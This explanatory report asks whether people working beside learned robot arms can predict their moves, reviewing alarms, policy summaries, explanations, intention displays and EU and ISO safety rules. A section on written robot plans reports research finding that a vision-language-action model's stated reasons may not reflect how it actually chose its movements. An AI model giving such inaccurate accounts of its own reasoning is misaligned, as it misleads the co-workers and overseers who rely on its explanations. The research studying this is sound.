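In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on a real robot, the best version of the alarm caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. In a cup-stacking task, it missed every failure that involved the first cup. When it caught a failure at the stove, it typically went off two seconds before the operator, whose only job was to watch for trouble, stopped the arm. For someone holding a chair leg with both hands, two seconds might be enough to let go and step back, but she would still have to guess which way the arm was about to move.

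## Can a summary of the policy teach people what to expect?

An alarm helps the woman at the bench only after something has begun to go wrong. Before her shift, an engineer could give her a *policy summary*, a short description or set of examples meant to show how the arm behaves overall, such as the sentence "The arm takes the nearest leg first" or ten clips of the arm at work. People often like such summaries, but fewer studies have checked whether people who see one predict the robot better.

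### From a log to a sentence

Hayes and Shah argued that a co-worker gains little from a robot's code, and they built a system that writes summaries of a controller and answers questions about it. The programmer first marks which functions in the software count as actions and which variables describe the robot's situation. While the robot runs, the system logs both and turns the log into a graph. Each node is a situation, and each arrow is an action that took the robot from one situation to the next. The graph has the same form whether a person wrote the controller or a network learned it.

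The nodes are still lists of numbers, so the programmer also writes *predicates*, which are yes-or-no tests with a phrase attached. The conveyor arm, for example, inspects a part when the feed signal is on and the part lies within half a metre. Three useful predicates for it would be "the feed is on" (F), "a part is in reach" (R) and "the part is left of centre" (L).

Suppose a worker asks, "When do you inspect the part?" The system collects the nodes where the arm inspected something and describes each by its predicates. It finds two descriptions:

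(F and R and L) or (F and R and not L)

The arm inspects parts on either side of the centre, so L makes no difference and the formula simplifies to "F and R". The system then fills in a template to produce "I inspect the part when the feed is on and a part is in reach." It would produce the same sentence for the if-then program and the thirteen-number network.

Answering Hayes and Shah's question "Why didn't you inspect the part?" takes one more step. Suppose the feed is on and the sensor reports a part at 0.6 metres, so the arm waits. The system describes the present situation (F, not R), finds the most similar situations in which the arm did inspect (F, R), and gives the difference as "I didn't inspect the part because no part was in reach." A worker who can see a part directly in front of the arm then knows, without reading any code, that the position sensor is probably wrong.

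The summary depends heavily on which situations the log contains. If the log has no case of a part being in reach with the feed off, "a part is in reach" is enough to separate inspecting from waiting. Methods that shorten formulas usually allow either outcome for combinations missing from the log, so the summary could become "I inspect the part when a part is in reach". A worker who believed this would expect the arm to move if a part is in reach, even with the feed off.

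### Three controllers, but no test with people

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on three kinds of controller. A part-inspection robot ran on hand-written logic, an agent in a grid world used a table of values it had learned by trial and error, and a deep neural network balanced a pole on a moving cart.

For the pole-balancing task, the system's summary of the network was compared with an expert's description. This is a sensible check, but the two can agree and still leave a reader unprepared. An expert might say to push the cart towards the side where the pole is falling, which applies however far the pole leans, but a summary built from a log covers only what happened while the log was being recorded. A network that balances well rarely lets the pole lean far, so the log would contain little about what the network does when the pole is about to fall, which a bystander might most want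 to know.

The researchers claim that the system helps non-experts diagnose faults, and the inspection example makes this plausible. But they did not test whether reading the summaries helped people predict what the robots would do.

The method also gets harder to use as the robot's job becomes more complex, because somebody has to write the predicates. Logic can't make up for a missing one. If the programmer had supplied "the part is within 30 cm" instead of "in reach", a part 40 cm away, which the arm inspects, and one 60 cm away, which it ignores, would have the same description, and no formula could separate them. For the chair, someone would have to write a reliable test for "the leg is slipping" that works from camera images.

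The other drawback is computing time. With n predicates there are 2ⁿ possible descriptions, which is 1,024 for ten predicates and about a billion for 30. The time needed to find the shortest formula can also grow exponentially. Faster methods find a fairly short formula, though not always the shortest, and that would probably be good enough for a co-worker.

### Showing only the moments that matter

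In most situations, a robot's exact choice of action hardly matters. A self-driving car on an empty motorway can drift slightly to either side without consequence, but it has to respond at once if it is following another car that brakes hard. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose showing people only the situations where the choice of action matters a lot, which they call *critical states*.

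To find them, they use Q(s, a), an estimate learned during training of the total future reward the robot will collect if it takes action a in state s. A state is critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) · Σ_a Q(s, a) > t

Here |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold the engineer chooses. Suppose a car can steer left, straight or right. On the empty road the three estimates might be 50, 49 and 48, so the best is 1 above the average. Behind a braking car they might be 45, −30 and −15, so the best is 45 above the average. With t = 20, only the situation behind the braking car exceeds the threshold.

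Because the estimates come from training, they can be wrong, and a user can learn from the errors. If the car brakes for pedestrians only at marked crossings, and its critical states include no pedestrians elsewhere, a passenger should be ready to take over when somebody steps off the kerb away from a crossing. This is hard because she has to notice what is missing and know the task well enough to judge which situations should be there.

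The researchers first tested how people react to such errors. They put together sets of critical states by hand for the video game Pong, with at most one error per set, and divided 72 people among six conditions. In one condition, people saw no states and learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then said whether they would take control in each of six situations.

Seeing the policy make a plainly wrong move sharply lowered people's trust, while missing or unnecessary states had no significant effect on trust. Even after seeing the policy respond correctly, almost half of people needlessly wanted control in a critical situation much like one it had just handled. People who knew only the win rate wanted control more often, but this was only a trend, with about 12 people per condition.

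For the main study, Huang and colleagues trained two driving policies that could be told apart by counting crashes only after about 1.3 million steps of driving from each. The worse policy had trained for less than a third as long and failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could manage. From 10,000 steps of each policy's driving, the researchers took the 1,000 most critical states, sorted them into ten clusters and picked the most critical state from each. All 60 participants saw both policies. Some saw these ten states, some watched a minute of driving, and some saw the policy act in randomly chosen states.

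People who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse policy than from the better one, while the other two groups made no significant distinction. Ten well-chosen pictures therefore gave people information that a minute of watching had not, which is good evidence that a summary of a neural network can improve decisions about it.

The study is weaker evidence about prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to take over, but never said what the car would do next. The test pooled seven critical situations, so people may have become warier of the worse policy overall without knowing where it would fail. They were also less inclined to take over from either policy than people in the other groups, which may be a mistake when the policy is the worse one. They could compare two policies, whereas the woman at the bench can watch only one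 robot arm.

### Examples from places the robot does not usually go

Critical states come from a log of the robot's ordinary work, which contains mostly ordinary situations. *Explaining robot policies* (Watkins, Huang and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends another kind of example, called exploratory states, when a robot will work in conditions unlike those of its training. These are situations the robot would not reach by itself.

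*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper by some of the same researchers, describes an experiment with such examples. A software agent had learned to reach a goal in a grid of four connected rooms, always starting in the same room. To make exploratory examples, the researchers paused the agent at a random moment, had a second policy steer it somewhere else, and then let it carry on. Each participant watched ten clips.

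In one task, the agent started in a different room, where it usually failed, and people chose which of three clips showed its real behaviour. In the other task, people predicted whether an agent would reach the goal from a given position.

| Clips that people had watched | Chose the real behaviour | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
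| Exploratory states | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give 33% in the first task, so people who saw exploratory clips did about as well as chance. The other groups did significantly worse, though each group had only ten people. One of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded, and people who had seen only successes in the familiar room presumably picked it. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. A summary made of typical examples can strengthen that assumption and leave people with worse predictions than if they had seen no summary.

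In the second task, the differences were not significant. Each policy could reach the goal from only one of the four rooms. If the test positions were spread evenly over the rooms, somebody who always answered "it will fail" would have scored about 75%, better than any group.

Another way to choose examples is by what they rule out. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, builds on earlier work that does this for robots with a written reward. In one of her tasks, a taxi delivers a package across a small grid. Every move costs 1, and driving through mud costs extra, but the learner doesn't know how much. Suppose the taxi takes eight moves to go around a patch of mud when it could have crossed it in six. If w is the extra cost of mud, the route it took must have been at least as good:

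8 ≤ 6 + w, so w ≥ 2

If the taxi elsewhere drives through mud to save four moves, w is at most 4. A learner could correctly predict from these two examples that the taxi will also cross mud to save six moves.

Narayan showed some people wrong examples, in which the taxi took a route it would not really take, and had them correct the route. Others had to explain why they expected a certain route. Her findings suggest that both exercises helped people remember the policy over time, which fits Horter and colleagues' results with contrasting arm movements. People who used the robot's choices to work out what it was penalized for, as in the mud example, made the best predictions. But this reasoning works only if the robot has a reward to discover, and an arm that copies its demonstrators may not have one.

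### Better descriptions, no better predictions

An engineer can also explain individual decisions and hope that people build up a picture of the whole policy. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested two common kinds of explanation with 124 people who had no background in AI. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. *Reward bars* split the estimate Q into parts that a person can name:

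Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

In their strategy game, the six parts included damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. If attacking a fort scored +120 for enemy losses and −30 for expected harm to friendly forts, a viewer could see both bars as well as the total of 90.

For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end they described how the agent worked. People who had seen both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than people who had seen neither. Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent overestimated the risk of harming friendly units.

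Yet their predictions did not get better as they went along, whichever explanation they had seen. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation. At four decisions, at least three quarters of the people without any explanation were right. At two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some people with both had tried to take every map and bar into account, while people without explanations relied on simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack whatever had the least health.

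So a person may be able to explain well how an agent works and still not know what it will do. The explanation may be more useful to someone repairing the agent. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) similarly found that saliency maps of a network that plays Pac-Man were no more helpful than plain screenshots for predicting its moves.

*Counterfactual* explanations, which show how a situation would have to differ for the agent to act differently, did somewhat better. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, point out that two situations can look alike but be many moves apart, for instance with a wall between them. Their method searches for a situation in which the agent would reliably take the other action. The agent must also be able to reach that situation in few steps and be likely to reach it under its own policy.

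A user study tested RACCER, a method for generating counterfactuals, in a grid world where an agent has to shoot a dragon. For each of two agents, participants saw ten situations, each with the agent's action and two counterfactuals, and then predicted the agent's action in ten new situations without help. The 63 people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76% of the time, and the 58 who saw an older method's were right 71% of the time. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one extra correct answer in 20.

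Every group received explanations, so the study can't show how much either method helped. People may have learned most of what they knew from the ten situations and actions. RACCER also did not help people choose between the two agents, one that saved costs and one that saved time. They picked the agent that suited a stated preference 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They still rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete than the older method's.

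### Reading while working

In all these experiments people could study the explanation without doing another task at the same time, whereas the woman would have to read it while holding a chair leg. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested both situations in the building game Minecraft. It came before the Overcooked experiment in which people could edit their partner's decision tree. The human player built a house while a computer-controlled partner fetched materials and crafted some of them. The partner followed decision trees with four leaves each. The researchers wrote these trees by hand to stand in for learned ones, so the results concern readable policies in general.

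In one study, 48 people watched recorded play, which stopped every two minutes for questions. At different times they saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the partner's current decision, or the partner's whole decision tree with the active branch highlighted. Explanations did not help people perceive what was going on, which they could already see on the screen. They did improve answers to harder questions about how the partner made decisions and what it would do next.

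In the other study, people built the house themselves. Novices did better with an explanation, but the more detailed kind could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations. Paleja and colleagues conclude that paying attention to the explanation hurt experts more than understanding their partner better helped them.

An experienced worker might therefore want to study a summary before the shift and then put it away. A new worker might benefit from a short phrase during the work, if she can understand it without looking up from the screws.

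### Newer trials

Language models have made written summaries much easier to produce. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses one to find patterns in an agent's behaviour and describe them in prose, which could remove much of the work that Hayes and Shah left to the programmer. People preferred these summaries to video-clip summaries and identified agents from them at least as accurately. But recognising an agent is easier than predicting what it will do. Someone who reads that one agent avoids walls and another breaks through them can tell the two apart without knowing what either will do in an open field.

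A fluent summary may also convince people more than it should. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) has a useful safeguard against this. Before rating the summaries, its 20 participants answered questions about a group of learned agents and found out how many they had got right. Knowing their scores makes it harder for people to praise a summary merely because it felt clear, although they might then base their ratings on those scores.

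Some recent work, such as *HiBRIDGE* (2026), uses real robots. Participants watch videos of a social robot talking with two other people. In one task, they predict the robot's decision before seeing any explanation, then judge which of two explanations fits better. The robot decides only what kind of thing to say and to whom, so its decisions involve no physical risk.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a real robot arm that should keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and a laptop. The arm names the feature it is unsure about, shows its current movement, or only asks for a demonstration. Naming the feature is a good use of an explanation, because a person who learns that the arm is unsure how far to stay from the laptop can demonstrate the right distance. The study measures how informative people's demonstrations are, but not whether those people could have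 predicted the arm's path.

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) also uses the example of a person teaching a robot arm to assemble a chair. One of the main open problems it lists is measuring people's working understanding of such a robot while they interact with it.

### Would any of this work for a vision-language-action model?

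No published trial seems to have compared how well people predict a VLA's movements with and without a summary of its policy. In related technical work, *Beyond performance*, by Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, adapts Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights influential parts of an image, to explain why the robot model Octo fails in unfamiliar industrial scenes. The resulting maps are meant to guide the development of better models. Results with saliency maps in games give little reason to expect that these maps would help a co-worker predict Octo better.

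The closest test with people is Sheidlower and colleagues' study, if success rates and descriptions of typical failures count as a simple summary. But its participants predicted only whether OpenVLA and other learned policies would succeed, not how the robots would move.

Several of the methods would need changes before anyone could try them on a VLA. Finding critical states requires the estimate Q, which imitation training doesn't produce. Huang and colleagues also describe a version that needs only the policy and finds states where the policy strongly favours a few actions. But they trained their policies to act as randomly as the task allowed, and they warn that ordinary training can produce a policy for which every state looks critical. The flow-matching policies that Pan and colleagues sampled might well have this problem, since they kept to one way of moving.

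A vision network like the one in *ConceptTree* could supply some of the predicates for Hayes and Shah's method, but its mistakes would end up in the summary. If it mistook a loosely held leg for a firmly held one, the log would show the arm letting go of firmly held legs for no apparent reason.

Exploratory examples are easier to transfer, because they require only a robot, a camera and someone to rearrange the bench. An engineer could shift a leg by 10 cm, take one away, cover the window or nudge the arm, and film several runs after each change. From these clips, the woman could learn that the arm sometimes reaches for where a leg used to be, which she would never see in a selection of successful runs. To test this fairly, the engineer would then show her new arrangements of the bench, ask her how likely each of several movements is, and compare her answers with those of someone who had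 spent the same time watching the arm do its ordinary work.

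## Can the robot announce its next move, and must it?

A policy summary has to prepare the woman for anything the arm might do during a shift, but while she is holding a chair leg, she mostly needs to know what it will do in the next few seconds. The arm could show her where it is going by the way it moves, with eyes or an arrow on a screen, with a picture of its path laid over the bench, or in a written sentence. Any such announcement can only be as good as the information it is based on, and a learned controller may not contain that information in a usable form.

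### Movement that gives the goal away

Engineers can make a planner's movements legible by adding the legibility formula to whatever the planner optimises, but a policy trained by imitation has no formula to add it to. In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) add legibility after training, without changing the original network.

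They began with a diffusion policy of about 70 million weights, trained on 200 simulated demonstrations per task. A program generated the demonstrations as curves that ranged from nearly straight to strongly bowed. The researchers then froze the policy and trained two small networks to adjust it, one on the most legible 20% of the demonstrations and the other on the most efficient 20%. Each small network looks at where the goals are and outputs two lists of numbers, γ and β, which change the values h in the policy's middle layer:

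h′ = γ · h + β

If every γ is 1 and every β is 0, the policy behaves as it did before. Other values push it towards bowed or straight paths.

The robot uses the legible style only when its goal would otherwise be unclear. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues call a scene ambiguous if an observer watching the robot take the most efficient path would favour the true goal over some other goal by less than a threshold τ. In the two-cup example, an observer who has seen 6.5 cm of the straight path gives the right cup a probability of 0.62 and the left one 0.38. The difference is 0.24, so with τ = 0.3 the robot should exaggerate. To save computing time, the robot checks whether another goal lies inside an ellipse that stretches from its own position to a little beyond its target, instead of calculating these probabilities.

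Switching styles makes sense given the tea study, where legible movement helped people when the cups stood close together but made no difference when they stood far apart. The researchers report more legible movement in ambiguous scenes and efficient movement in the others, in simulations of an arm reaching for one of two blocks and a wheeled robot driving to one of two places.

However, they measured legibility by geometry. Their score adds up the robot's distance from the wrong goal at each step t, divided by t so that early steps count most. It doesn't model an observer, so it keeps rising as the robot swings wider, even when, as with the cups, a wider swing gives people almost no more information. A longer path can also score higher just because it has more steps. The results are good evidence that engineers can steer a frozen policy towards a chosen style, but not that people recognise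 its goal sooner.

The method would also be hard to apply to the arm at the bench. The method's policy received the coordinates of its goal and of the alternative. A VLA gets camera images and an instruction, but not a list of the things the woman might think it is reaching for. The VLA would also need to have learned curved movements already. If all the demonstrators reached straight for the legs, the most legible fifth of their demonstrations would still be nearly straight.

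### Eyes and arrows

A screen can show the goal before the arm moves. Lara Naendrup-Poell and Linda Onnasch of the Technische Universität Berlin tested this with Sawyer, an industrial robot arm with a built-in display. Pupil Labs' *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?* summarises their two studies, the second a repeat of the first with new participants. Pupil Labs makes the eye-tracking glasses the participants wore, so it has an interest in the method, though not obviously in which cue worked best.

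Participants sat facing the robot and had to predict its next target as quickly and accurately as possible. The display showed a pair of abstract eyes, an arrow, or nothing. Both cues helped people anticipate the movement, but the eyes had a larger and more consistent effect. The eyes also drew people's gaze to the correct target faster.

Partway through, the cues pointed at the wrong target for a while. People immediately looked less at the display and more at the arm, and used its movement to judge where it was going. Their trust dropped sharply, then recovered gradually once the cues were right again. This happened in both studies. Trust seemed to rise during the first, error-free part, but the rise was not statistically significant.

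People noticed quickly when the robot's eyes were wrong. They were well placed to notice, because they were facing the robot and their only task was to predict its moves. But the woman might glance at the eyes, look down at her screws, and never see the arm go somewhere else.

The researchers could show a correct cue because they knew the target. A VLA usually has no stored target that a display could show. Software could guess the target from where the current action chunk is heading, but only once the chunk extends far enough to distinguish one leg from another.

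### Drawing the path on the bench

An augmented-reality headset could draw the arm's upcoming path over what the wearer sees, and a projector above the bench could do the same for everyone nearby. The woman could then see where she can safely keep her forearm, which eyes and arrows don't show.

An engineer could base the drawing on the current action chunk, but the robot is committed to only a small part of each chunk. In Li and colleagues' conveyor experiment, an execution horizon of 15 fixed only 0.75 seconds of the arm's movement at a time. A preview of the committed movement would cover 0.75 seconds right after the arm switched to a new chunk and almost nothing just before the next switch. On average, it would cover less than 0.4 seconds, which is about as long as people need to react.

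The display could also draw the rest of the chunk. A 50-movement chunk would cover 2.5 seconds, but the robot would normally replace everything after the first 0.75 seconds with a new chunk based on a newer image. The later part of the drawing would therefore be a forecast. The forecast would probably be decent while nothing on the bench changed, and would be least reliable just after something did.

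An engineer could make the preview more reliable by lengthening the execution horizon, but the arm would then be slower to respond to surprises. If it commits to two seconds of movement, it can show the woman two seconds of reliable path, but it also carries on for up to two seconds after a leg slips, unless a separate safety system stops it.

### Plans in words

Some VLAs write down what they are about to do. In *embodied chain-of-thought*, the network first produces text about the task, then movements based on both that text and the camera images. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, also writes its reasoning in ordinary language before it moves. Engineers adopted the technique mainly because breaking a long task into steps can make robots more successful, but a co-worker could also read the text.

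Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 this way in *Do What You Say*. The text it writes has three parts: the whole plan, what the robot has done so far, and what it needs to do now. For the chair, the last part might be "pick up the left back leg". The network itself decides when to switch between writing and moving. To get training data, the researchers had a Gemini model split videos of demonstrations into steps and describe each step, and then checked the descriptions by hand.

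| Way of announcing | What it can tell her | How far ahead | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible movement | Which object | From early in the reach | The movement itself |
| Eyes or an arrow | Which object or direction | Before the reach begins | Software that has to know the target |
| A drawn path | Where the arm will travel | Usually under a second for certain | The current action chunk |
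| A written plan | Which step, and sometimes why | The whole step | Text the network produces before moving |

Of the four, only the written plan gives the order of the steps, which mattered most in Fisac and colleagues' studies. Unless a synthetic voice reads the plan aloud, she has to look away from her work to read it, and that kind of distraction hurt the experts' performance in Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft study.

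### Does the arm do what the plan says?

Wu and colleagues found that on simulated tasks like those in the training data, the robot's written plans were correct every time. Most failures happened because the movements did not carry out the plan. In one example, the plan was to pick up the alphabet soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese.

One way to make a robot's movements match its written plan leaves the network unchanged. After writing a plan, the network generates several possible sequences of movements. The system simulates each one up to the point where the network would write again, and a vision-language model judges which sequence's outcome best matches the plan. The robot carries out only that sequence. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on tasks that combined known skills in new ways.

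The size of those gains roughly indicates how often the robot's movements had departed from a plan it could have followed. This is a lower limit, because the method can't help when none of the sequences matches the plan. The method also needs a simulator to predict what each sequence will do. An accurate one was available in these tests because the robot was itself simulated. A simulator for the chair would have to predict how a loose leg slides in the gripper and what the woman does meanwhile.

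Wu and colleagues call a plan faithful if the robot's movements bring about what the plan describes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition.

They call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the network arrived at its action and functional if it improves performance, so reasoning can be functional without being faithful.

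The difference matters to the woman when the text includes a reason. Suppose the display reads "You have finished the seat, so I am bringing the left back leg", and the arm brings that leg. The announced move was correct, but if the arm was actually responding to the empty space in front of her, the stated reason was wrong. The next time she clears the space before finishing the seat, she will wrongly expect the arm to wait.

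Foutter and colleagues studied driving models that write a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then output a path. They compared two versions of a model called Alpamayo on 200 scenes. One was trained on annotated demonstrations, and the other also had reinforcement learning, which improves the path. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The version with reinforcement learning often chose a better path even when its reasoning was no better, and sometimes when it was worse. This evidence is indirect, and only one person judged each pair of texts, but it suggests that training can improve a model's actions without improving its explanations of them.

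A proper test of the link between the text and the action would be to overwrite part of the text and see whether the action changes to match. If "keep lane" is replaced with "turn right", the car should turn right. Such interventions are impractical during training, so the researchers check consistency instead. They compare five pairs, including the scene with its description, the description with the justification, and the decision with the path. A text passes only if every pair does. If each pair passed 95% of the time independently, the whole text would pass 77% of the time.

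They trained a second network to do this check and rewarded the driving model for passing. They report that this improved faithfulness by 4% over training that rewards agreement between text and action, and by 18% over training on path error alone. They also edited images to create rare situations, for instance by adding or removing a fallen tree that blocks the lane. A car that changes lanes because of the tree should drive straight on once the tree is gone. Their model responded to these edits 1.6 times as much as a leading model did.

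Passing all five checks doesn't prove that the text guides the action. The researchers point out that a network could generate a perfectly consistent justification while computing its path some other way.

### When a wrong announcement is worse than none

Without an announcement, the woman would watch the arm and wait until its goal was clear. With one, she can start earlier, but she may also stop watching. Let q be the share of announcements that are right, g the time she saves by acting on a right one, and L the time she loses by acting on a wrong one. Acting on them pays only if

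q · g > (1 − q) · L, so L < g · q / (1 − q)

Suppose the worker saves three seconds per leg when the robot's announcement is right. If 80% of announcements are right, she saves time overall only if a wrong one delays her by less than 12 seconds. At 95% the limit is 57 seconds, and at 99% it is about five minutes. Picking up a dropped leg takes perhaps 20 seconds, so 95% would be good enough for that. An injured hand would set her back far more than five minutes, so even 99% would be too low if a wrong announcement led to one.

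The calculation assumes that wrong announcements are spread evenly, which is unlikely. According to Wu and colleagues, movements depart from the plan most often in unfamiliar scenes. The woman could therefore see hundreds of correct announcements on ordinary days, learn to rely on them, and get her first wrong one after somebody has rearranged the bench. In the Berlin studies, people who noticed the robot's eyes pointing the wrong way sensibly went back to watching the arm, but somebody who has no reason to look up can't do that.

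An announcement that comes straight from the committed movements is safer in this respect, because it is wrong only if something interrupts the arm. A written plan extends further ahead, but training may not have reliably linked the text to the movement. Showing the two together would help, because she could then notice if the text names the left leg while the drawn path bends to the right.

### What European law requires

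Section 1.1.6 of Annex III to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to minimise operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, taking a list of ergonomic principles into account. The last principle covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately and "communicate its planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" in a way operators can understand.

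The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force, and sellers may keep selling machines that were lawfully on the market under it before that date. A robot arm bought this autumn therefore doesn't have to meet the new rule.

The rule also has limits. It applies "where relevant", and under the annex, if the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet an objective, the machine must come as close as possible. A manufacturer could fairly argue that nobody can yet state reliably *why* a VLA moves as it does. The rule doesn't require the announcement to be true, although the manufacturer's compulsory risk assessment ought to identify a misleading display as a hazard. The rule protects "operators", meaning people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The woman probably counts as one, but a colleague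 who walks past the bench is an "exposed person", whom this rule doesn't mention.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most learned controllers stop learning before they reach the customer. Whether the rule covers them depends on what "self-evolving behaviour" means. Neither the regulation's general definitions nor those in Annex III explain the term.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that the regulation covers frozen networks because it addresses learned behaviour that is hard to foresee, whenever the learning took place. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so a broad reading suits its business. But its argument has some merit, because a person standing beside the arm faces the same uncertainty no matter when its weights last changed.

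*UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), an article by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the provisions as keeping a machine within safe limits while its behaviour evolves during operation. That fits a network that continues to learn. But the article also says that any machinery using machine learning for safety functions will need certification by an outside body, which would include machinery with frozen networks.

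The wording of the regulation seems to favour the narrow reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that, when the machine is put on the market, they can foresee as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. This makes most sense if the behaviour will change afterwards. The rule restricting changes to settings also mentions a machine's "learning phase". But the text doesn't exclude frozen networks, and a court or the European Commission could decide otherwise. The consultancy IBF Solutions reports that the Commission plans to publish its official guide to the regulation in the last quarter of 2026.

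Several other requirements apply whatever the answer to that question. Under the same list of ergonomic principles, manufacturers of all machinery must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which fairly describes working beside an arm one can't predict. Nothing that a machine holds may fall, so a dropped chair leg is a legal problem. If the operator can't make sure that the danger zone is empty and the machine doesn't prevent starting while someone is in it, the machine must give a sound or light signal before it starts, early enough for people to get away. This signal announces that the machine is about to start, but doesn't indicate which way it will move.

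### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It changed how these rules relate to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but did not change section 1.1.6 or the January 2027 date.

Before the amendment, a machine with a high-risk AI system would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act's technical requirements for such systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

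Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. Its example is a hypothetical forklift whose AI-controlled brake fails to recognise a person, with no record to show the driver why. The Machinery Regulation does require self-evolving machines to record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the record is only for national authorities that request it, so it wouldn't help the driver directly. The requirement also depends on the same undefined term.

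The new requirements may not apply to the chair-building arm's controller anyway. According to the amendment's preamble, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only automate work or make it more efficient don't have one. If a VLA fetches the chair legs and a separate safety system stops the arm when someone comes too close, the VLA probably has no safety function.

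### Protecting people who guess wrong

Industrial robot safety already divides the labour this way. ISO 10218:2025, the current international standard for industrial robots, builds on the approach of ISO/TS 15066, which doesn't rely on people predicting what the robot will do.

One method keeps the robot and the person far enough apart to allow for how far each moves while the robot reacts and brakes. Suppose the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres in those 0.7 seconds. The arm covers 0.3 metres before it starts braking and about 0.2 while it brakes. The robot must therefore begin to react when the person is 1.62 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors, so it would hardly ever move at a shared workbench.

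The other method allows contact but limits how hard it can be. In a simple model, the part of the body that the robot hits acts like a spring of stiffness k, and the peak force F depends on the speed of impact v:

F = v · √(μ · k), where 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

Suppose an arm has an effective mass of 10 kg and a force limit of 150 newtons. If it could hit a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, it may move at up to 0.73 metres per second. If it could hit a torso of 40 kg with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the speed limit falls to 0.34 metres per second. A reach of 1.2 metres then takes 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds at full speed.

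The slower arm wastes some of the woman's time but gives her longer to see where the arm is going. This method is meant to make contact harmless, as when the arm bumped people's outstretched hands in Xu and colleagues' radio study. It works less well when the arm is holding a screwdriver, because the same force does more damage through a narrow tip. Neither method prevents the arm from bringing the wrong leg or letting go too early.

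Both methods also assume that a robot is safe once it has stopped. That is true of an arm bolted to a bench, but a humanoid robot on two legs has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. The European Union's regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over and emergency stops not to create additional risks, but it doesn't explain how a walking robot could satisfy both requirements. In 2025 ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance actively. Such a robot could crouch or sit down before it cuts the power, but that takes time and space, and anyone standing close needs to know which way it will go down.
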